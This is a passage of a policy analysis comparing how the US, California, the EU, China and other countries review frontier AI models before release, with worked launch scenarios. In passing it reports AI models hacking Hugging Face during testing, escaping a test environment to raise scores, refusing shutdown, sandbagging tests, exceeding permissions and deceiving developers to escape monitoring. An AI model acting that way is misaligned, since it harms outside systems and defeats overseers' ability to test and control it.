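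That same day, two OpenAI models began the attack on Hugging Face during internal testing. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A review focused on launches will miss this kind of danger unless it also covers how developers use models internally.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

By 3 August, the administration had finished the voluntary framework that the order required. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials did not plan to publish it.

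Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would let testers see something like the final product but leave less time to fix serious problems.

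The framework does not currently cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios adds that the text cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell's sources said officials might include open models later.

The exemption has a practical basis because open models are still behind the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers that a voluntary American process would not reach. But nobody can recall open weights, which weakens the case for the exemption. If open models reach the level that worried officials in June, the exemption will be hard to justify.

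Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. National security is a good reason to classify the cyber benchmark, since a detailed list of tasks could help attackers or let developers train for the test. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours technological progress, accepts this but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text. Companies not invited to the briefing have a further complaint, because they don't know the rules that their larger competitors have been told.

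*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it limits the sharing of models with foreign governments.

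### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that campaigns for new federal AI legislation, thinks the administration now licenses AI models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together the steps do. He says a White House request was no longer easy to decline after the export ban on Anthropic, because every developer knew what could follow a refusal. He also points to an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light".

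The White House says it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. The executive order rules out using its testing process as a licence, and the administration describes its interventions as responses to exceptional cyber abilities. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this account. The company was already working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before the action against Anthropic, so fear of an export ban cannot explain all of its cooperation. That fear may still explain why OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it openly disliked.

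The federal measures differ a good deal in legal force:

| Measure | Models covered | Published standard for passing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models from companies that signed | None | The developer |
| August framework | Closed state-of-the-art models with security risks, reportedly | None | The developer |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | One family of models | None | The developer, under government pressure |
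| Export letter of 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | The Commerce Department, for access by foreigners |

Only the export letter was a licence requirement in the strict sense. It applied to two models already on the market and formally did not restrict American users, but it shut both models down completely. A similar letter sent before a launch could block a release. The United States therefore has something like an emergency power to stop closed models, though its legal reach is uncertain. It has no general rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model.

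For the biggest developers, a voluntary review may differ little from a compulsory one. They have a lot to lose from a dispute with the government, and the June ban gives them good reason to comply. Critics from several political camps worry that officials could use this leverage to punish companies they dislike. When the ban came, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk.

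### The case for speed and voluntary cooperation

The administration's defenders base their case on American leadership in AI. In the executive order, Trump credits that lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with heavy regulation. The defenders also see advanced AI as a means of defence. They argue that the country is safer if its hospitals, banks and agencies get the best models quickly, and that a long approval process would leave them using weaker tools while attackers improve theirs.

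Competition with China makes delaying a release look riskier. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad. Customers who suddenly lose access to an American model have a reason to look for one that Washington cannot cut off. Chatham House points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow development at the frontier, so the developer's research may continue anyway.

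Defenders also see cooperation as a better way to learn. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI and said the agreements with industry help the centre do more of it. Developers can offer early access, explain how a model works and fix a weakness while officials are still testing. The participants can revise the process without waiting for Congress. Altman called the GPT-5.6 review "very productive" and expected the next one to go better. Companies that cooperate may get closer help from the security agencies in return.

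These are good arguments against a slow or rigid review, but they are less persuasive against binding review in general. GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by 13 days, which is a modest delay if the changes made the model meaningfully safer. Fable 5 was unavailable for longer, and its customers had no warning. Much of the harm to business in that case came from unpredictability, which clear rules would reduce. Voluntary cooperation also depends on a company's willingness to take part. When Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, the government used an export law that Congress had not designed for the purpose.

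### The state laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents to the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026.

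SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

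A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give California some information about models that are never released to the public, although the state relies on what the companies report.

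A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, so public embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits may well matter more than the fine.

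New York's amended law is similar to California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office to oversee frontier developers.

Illinois has kept much the same definitions and core duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The state's main addition is an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party, which Dunne (2026) says no other American jurisdiction requires. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but a company with a weak plan could still pass, and the audit may come months after a model's release.

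Under each of these laws, a developer that publishes the required documents can release its model without waiting for an official to read them or approve the release. The states can penalise a developer for missing or false information, but their laws set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, argues that the law's main benefit is the evidence it gives regulators, who can use it to write better rules. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, while the state gains the means to check their claims.

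This works only if someone can check. The Carnegie report urges California to build its evaluation capacity and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will rely largely on what companies tell it, much as the EU's AI Office does despite its far stronger powers.

The three laws could still have national influence because they are similar enough that a developer can use most of its California framework elsewhere. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

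## China: security assessment and filing before public launch

In mainland China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The CAC can keep a service off the market by not accepting the filing. The required tests mainly check for content that Chinese law prohibits, and they reveal little about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

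### Which services need a filing

The rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there are exempt, so a developer does not have to file a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

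Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is a smaller concession than it looks, because in practice a general chatbot that anyone can use counts as able to influence opinion. The quoted phrase was already in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*.

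Whether a service needs a filing thus depends on its possible influence on the public, not on the model's training compute or dangerous abilities. A small model in a popular chat app needs a filing, while a far more capable one that only its developer's engineers use does not. Because the Measures regulate services, it is unclear whether they cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for download. If the same company runs a public chatbot on the model, the chatbot needs a filing.

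### From self-assessment to a filing number

The procedure has grown up around the Measures, which contain little detail about it. It usually runs as follows:

1. The company tests its model and training data, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
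3. The provincial office reviews the documents, may try out the model itself, and can ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it accepts the filing, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office and does not need a national filing. Apps already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

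By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the CAC's latest count in *Notice on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, including three for services that run on phones and one for a service that imitates human companionship or conversation. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC has therefore accepted about 50 filings a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

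Foreign companies use the procedure too. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to iPads and laptops, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

Chinese law distinguishes filing (*bei'an*) from licensing, and the Chinese term suggests that an authority merely puts a document on record. In practice, however, companies wait for clearance before a public launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it. For this reason, the James Madison Institute calls the Chinese system licensing.

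Neither the Measures nor the CAC's notice lists the grounds for refusing a filing, and the Measures set no deadline for a decision. Officials can presumably refuse a model that fails the standard tests or an application with missing documents. It is less clear whether they can refuse a model that meets these requirements but worries them for another reason. The CAC publishes only the services that succeed, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants fail, give up or change their models to satisfy a reviewer.

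After launch, officials can still inspect a service, require its provider to explain the training data and algorithms, and order the provider to suspend the service. In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). The number of products is more than six times the number of services and apps that have ever filed or registered, which suggests that many products reach users without going through either procedure.

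### What the test measures

The details of the assessment are in technical standards from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in early 2024. Companies applying for a filing had to follow its assessment chapter and submit the results. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the new standard as recommended, but a company that needs a filing has good reason to treat it as compulsory.

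TC260-003 sorts 31 risks into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
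| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

The company writes its own question banks and draws samples from them. The model has to meet three requirements:

| What the company checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are acceptable, across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
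| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first requirement, people judge one sample, and the company then repeats the check with keyword matching and an automatic classifier. Each round has to reach 90%. The questions in the third bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass just by blocking every sensitive topic.

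The company also checks its training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or harmful, the company should not use that source. It then examines at least 4,000 items from the finished dataset by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

These figures are TC260-003's. The national standard grew out of it and uses the same general approach, though individual requirements may differ.

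### A model that fails by three answers

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Reviewers find 912 of 1,000 answers acceptable, or 91.2%, which is enough to pass that part of the test, and the two automatic rounds give similar results. The chatbot refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 4%, which also passes. But it fails the test overall because it refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 94%, and it needed to refuse at least 285.

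The company responds with a stricter filter. The chatbot now refuses 291 of the forbidden questions (97%), but it also refuses 24 of the harmless ones (8%), which is too many, so it fails again. To pass, the company has to train the model to distinguish the two kinds of question more accurately.

This is a pass criterion with numbers that a company can check before it applies. The EU's Code of Practice leaves such limits to each developer, and the American reviews of 2026 had no published standard. But the Chinese criterion counts every bad answer equally, which is odd for a safety test. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still meet the first requirement. For 14 of the 31 risks, the question bank needs only 20 questions each, or 1% of the minimum total, so a model could get every question about one such risk wrong and still pass the overall test. An average like this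 makes sense for problems that are common and individually minor, such as biased remarks, but works badly for rare answers that could do enormous damage.

The test also measures how a model responds to ordinary questioning. If the chatbot in the example is capable of breaking into a bank's network but declines when asked directly, the refusal counts in its favour. To find out what the model can do, testers would have to give it tools, remove its safeguards and spend time drawing out its abilities, none of which TC260-003 requires.

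### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

TC260 developed the subject further in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document it updates every September. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main changes in the 2025 version as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading their severity. The risks listed in version 2.0 include the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding, but that the CAC guided the work and that the framework could preview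 technical standards and possibly regulations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is considerably more concrete about AI agents. It has an appendix on managing their risks and describes models that refused to shut down or deliberately did worse in tests to hide what they could do. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which matches OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

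On cyber risk, the drafters expect AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks. They also consider the possibility that an agent might start an attack nobody asked for because it helps finish a legitimate task. In the preface, they raise the prospect of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control, and they call for research towards common rules on catastrophic risks.

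Formally, a company could ignore all of this guidance and still get its filing. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the framework will matter anyway. In the interview *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), he says it is not mandatory law but calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. This seems plausible, since TC260 also writes the filing standards and could move items from the guidance into the test.

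TC260's other recent work deals more with how companies run their services. In September 2025, it released a standard on emergency response for generative AI, covering risks such as misinformation and cyberattacks (Trivium China, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard*, 2025). In January 2026, it circulated a draft guide to the secure use of AI applications (TC260, 2026), which it wrote with banks, ministries' technical centres and companies including Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

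The clearest call for testing dangerous abilities comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. The three led a group with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as foreign institutions. The report sorts risks by urgency and by how bad and reversible the consequences would be. It recommends a fast response to frequent but limited harms such as fraud. Where harm could be widespread and hard to undo, it recommends testing models before deployment through evaluations of dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down a system.

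The results could justify stronger safeguards, limits on use or a delayed release. For capabilities that could lead to superintelligence, Qiao and colleagues urge caution even in research until developers have established adequate safety. This approach is much closer to the frontier safety tests that the EU and the United States discuss than to the filing test. But their report is a scholarly assessment and does not represent the position of the Chinese government or any contributor.

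Chinese institutions are already building parts of this. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs ForesightSafety Bench, which includes tests in simulated operating systems and databases. In these tests, some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a person interrupted them. In July 2026, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. These efforts show that China has the expertise, but companies remain free to decide how much of it to use.

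### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, recently made such a decision in public. In October 2026 it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

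In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. He notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were available. It was sensible to do this work before releasing the weights, because open weights cannot be recalled once released.

The cut removed only about a sixth of the increase that the new model would otherwise have shown over Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33% on the same test. People who download the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. It is good that Moonshot reduced this ability when it apparently had no legal duty to do so, but a regulator with a limit on cyber ability might well have asked for more.

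### New laws and a missing one

China has added several rules since 2023 without changing the basic procedure. Providers must label AI-generated content, and rules for services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. The CAC and other bodies also issued policy guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI directly for the first time. Under its new Article 20, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure while improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives the government a firmer basis for future regulation, but it does not require any particular test before release or create a licence for frontier models.

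China still had no general AI law in July 2026, when its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up the drafting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, after the CAC issued its rules on generative AI, it preferred to work through TC260's annual updates rather than rush into new binding laws. Technical documents are quicker to revise than a statute, but a general law would be the obvious place to define a frontier model, settle what officials can refuse, and extend the rules to models that a company uses only internally.

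### The government's case for joining development and security

Chinese officials treat safety rules and technological progress as compatible. The first article of the Interim Measures lists both the healthy development of generative AI and the protection of national security and the public interest as aims. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes risk prevention the starting point for governance. On this view, people and businesses will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and a serious accident would set the whole industry back.

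The government also argues that its approach leaves room for mistakes. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal business use. TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision, and wants the strictness of the rules to depend on a system's use, ability and scale. In China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes officials as running alongside developers and adjusting the rules as the technology changes. Wen similarly sees three versions of the framework in three years as a strategy of small, quick steps.

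The record partly supports this case. The number of filings is growing faster than last year, and a company such as Moonshot can release a model near the frontier under the system. The review before launch has not prevented China from building a large AI industry. But the record does not show that the review is a small burden, because nobody outside the government knows which products it delayed or which ones companies never tried to launch.

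### Censorship, secrecy and thin testing

The most common objection is that China's assessment protects the government at least as much as the public. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes the system as deeply tied to information control and state supervision, and as a blend of safety, industrial strategy and political control. The test supports this description. TC260-003 lists content against "core socialist values" as the first of five groups of risks. It requires at least 50 questions for each risk in that group and in the discrimination group, compared with 20 for each risk in the other three. A model could fail for accurately answering a question about a subject that the authorities suppress.

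Defenders can point out that the limit on refusals pushes companies to answer harmless questions about Chinese politics and history. But it doesn't help users who want an answer that the rules forbid, and a more accurate test wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks people should be free to seek such answers.

A democratic government could use the same sequence of company tests, official review and permission to launch without the censorship, with questions about weapons instead of subversion. Carvao himself thinks testing before release is defensible if it is targeted and transparent. He warns that review becomes risky without legal limits, clear standards, rights of appeal, deadlines and protection from political interference. Of these, China does well only on clear standards, because it has published standards for its content test. The lack of deadlines and grounds for refusal gives officials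 wide discretion, and companies have strong reason to block more than the rules require.

Some Chinese officials largely agree with the critics about the quality of the tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, told state media in September that compliance testing "needs improvement" (有待完善). He called for regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to check how well a model's guardrails work. Li proposes combining the company's own assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and updating the tests as models develop. This would make it harder for a company to pass with a convenient set of questions it wrote itself.

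Testing for catastrophic risk would require more than better checking of the existing test. The CAC would need to adopt capability evaluations like those Qiao and colleagues recommend and decide what result should stop a launch. It can already withhold a filing, a power that the EU's AI Office and CAISI lack, so the change could come through a new standard. The new test would still miss models that a company keeps for internal use unless the government also narrowed the exemption in the Interim Measures.

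## The same model under each system

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and the company wants to launch it worldwide on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has annual revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has a testing agreement with CAISI. Under the rules in force in December 2026, it could launch then in the EU and the United States without anyone's approval, but in mainland China the CAC would first have to accept a filing.

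### Preparing for the launch

The EU's duties start earliest. The model's training compute is 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. If training takes 100 days at a steady pace, the run passes the EU threshold on day 2 and California's on day 20. The company knows when it plans the run that it will pass the EU threshold, so it has to notify the Commission at about the time training begins.

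Before launch, the company must test the model's hacking abilities and compare the results with the risk tiers it has set for itself. It must also use outside evaluators, unless an early search finds nobody qualified. The AI Office receives the full model report on 1 March, or as late as 22 March if the company sends an interim report by 1 March. The Commission would struggle to show a likely breach in time to stop the launch, because it may not yet have seen the evidence.

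US federal law doesn't require the company to do anything before launch. Still, this is the kind of model that worried officials in June, and the NSA can assess it and label it a "covered frontier model". The company can decline to hand over the model but cannot opt out of that assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the executive order, the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company might not learn how its model scored.

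If the company takes part in the voluntary review, it has to work back from its launch date. To give trusted partners two weeks with the model, it must give them access on 15 February. The government's 30 days come before that, so officials need access by 16 January. The officials might then ask for a longer partner phase. The company could refuse, but it would take into account what happened to Anthropic.

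The Commerce Department could stop foreign access with another export letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department gave in June. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a rule against diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for finding a risk of diversion, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners. The letter also departed from three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that said export controls did not cover remote use of software. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter. A company that received a similar letter could argue the same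 points in court, but its launch date would probably pass before a ruling.

California requires a transparency report, and the due date depends on what counts as deployment. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. Giving the model to CAISI on 16 January therefore doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to partners on 15 February to secure their own networks probably does. The report would then be due two weeks before the public launch.

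That report might contain little about the model's most worrying ability. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A model that finds flaws for a human hacker who then directs the attack seems to fall outside the definition. State officials don't have to read the report before the launch and can't block the launch because of it.

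In China, the company would have to pass the content test and wait for a decision on its filing. That decision has no deadline, so the company can't promise customers there a launch on 1 March. Officials may try out the model during their review. The company might not want to give them access to a model that is strong at hacking, and the US Commerce Department could forbid it. If the company leaves mainland China out of the launch, the filing rules require nothing from it.

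These differences need not lead to different versions of the model. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, which are cheap compared with training. The opposing view is that signatories will find it cheaper to adopt the EU Code's safety measures worldwide, because those measures apply to the model itself. The second view seems right about this company's tests and safeguards, because the company would gain little by weakening them for customers outside Europe.

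### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was a similar real case. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, first to business users in a programme called Daybreak.

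The US government had examined Astra under the voluntary process, which Altman called "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because officials had no approval to withhold. The EU did not clear the model either. OpenAI's own rating determined which safeguards Astra needed. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials thought those safeguards were good enough or just had no objection they wanted to press.

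### The four systems compared

| | European Union | US federal practice | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 FLOP, or designation for equivalent capabilities or impact | Classified cyber benchmark | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Public service able to influence opinion |
| Tester | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | Developer | Developer or a hired firm; officials may also test |
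| Evidence | Report on tests, safeguards and remaining risk | The model itself | Summaries of risk assessments | Content test results, test questions and blocked keywords |
| Pass criterion | Developer's own risk tiers, under the Code | None published | Developer's own thresholds | Published minimum scores |
| Power to block | Commission, in urgent cases with a likely breach | Commerce Department, for foreign access | None | CAC, by not accepting the filing |
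| Timing | No wait for approval | Up to 30 days before partners get access, if the developer takes part | No wait for approval | No deadline for a decision |
| Publicity | Risk report goes to the AI Office | Framework unpublished | Framework and report published, with redactions | List of accepted filings only |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining review; criminal and civil penalties under export law | Up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service, among others |
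| Open weights | Covered | Reportedly outside the framework | Covered | Unclear if the company only offers a download |
| Internal use | Disputed | An export letter can restrict foreign staff | Confidential summaries to the state | Exempt |

### If a Chinese company publishes the weights

Now suppose a Chinese company has trained the same model and puts its weights online for anyone to download. The AI Act still applies if the company places the model on the EU market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some basic duties unless their model has systemic risk. The Commission could fine the company, though it might struggle to collect if the company has no business in Europe. It could also order the model's withdrawal, which would stop new downloads from the official source but wouldn't affect copies people already have.

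The US government has even less control. The August framework reportedly leaves out open models, and a Chinese company releasing its own weights from China isn't exporting anything from the United States. CAISI can download and test the model only after its public release.

California's law is broader as written. It counts making a model available for copying as deployment, and its definition of a frontier developer is not limited to American companies. But if the company earns less than $500 million, it only has to provide a basic report on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses, with no summary of catastrophic risks.

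China, where the company is based, has the best chance of stopping the release. But its filing rules may not cover a model that is only offered for download, and even a filing for a public chatbot would not involve a test of the model's hacking ability. Officials could no doubt pressure the company in other ways. Under all four systems, then, the company could release this model without any official having tested its most dangerous ability.

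### If the model stays inside the company

Suppose instead that the American company never releases the model and uses it only for its own research. China's filing rules exempt this use. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties apply. The American voluntary review takes place before a model goes to trusted partners, so a company that plans no release has no obvious point at which to start it.

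California has the clearest rules for this case. The company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

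The duty to report incidents is narrower. Most reportable events involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A model's break-in to another company's servers during a test, such as the one by OpenAI's model in July, might not qualify if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed well below $1 billion.

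Export control may be the strongest federal tool here. The June letter initially covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Two weeks later, the department exempted them, but only for Mythos 5. A similar letter could disrupt internal use at any laboratory with many foreign researchers. But it would restrict people based on nationality, so American staff could continue the same dangerous experiment.

### If the company used less compute

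Finally, suppose better methods let the company reach the same abilities with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. California's law would no longer apply, because its definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would also fall outside California's law, but not the EU's.

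The Commission can still designate the smaller model if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the model does not cross the compute threshold that would require the company to report it, so officials might learn what it can do only after its release. The US federal review handles this case better because the NSA's benchmark measures ability directly. China still requires a filing for a public chatbot, whatever its size.

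### South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and other middle powers

A worldwide launch also involves countries that host no frontier developer. The survey by Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment and thirty provided for an independent third party, with some overlap. Most of the 136 named a type of test but didn't state what result would be good enough. The survey covers only official texts, so it can't show how companies behave.

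South Korea's rules come closest to the EU's. Its 2025 Framework Act and 2026 decree require AI businesses, including model developers, to assess and manage risk. In the survey, only South Korea and the EU use a capability threshold and can designate individual models. The Korean rules would probably cover a model as large as the one in the example. They mention critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but not weapons or loss of control.

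It is less certain that Korea requires developers to test their models. In their summary, Schwab and colleagues find no binding duty to test outside the EU, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. Either way, Korea's safety institute has no enforcement powers, so a bad result there would not by itself delay the launch.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also runs uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The institute has no statutory mandate and examines only models that companies choose to submit. The company in the example could therefore launch in Britain without contacting the institute, but it would lose the advice of some very experienced testers.

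The survey lists no binding law of this kind in Japan, which relies on guidance and government purchasing. To sell to Japanese ministries, the company must fill in check sheets on testing and conformity, and the model goes through verification before release and again after a major update. A company selling only to the public has no such duty. But one Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If that is generally true, Japan's nonbinding guidance may have more effect than some binding laws elsewhere.

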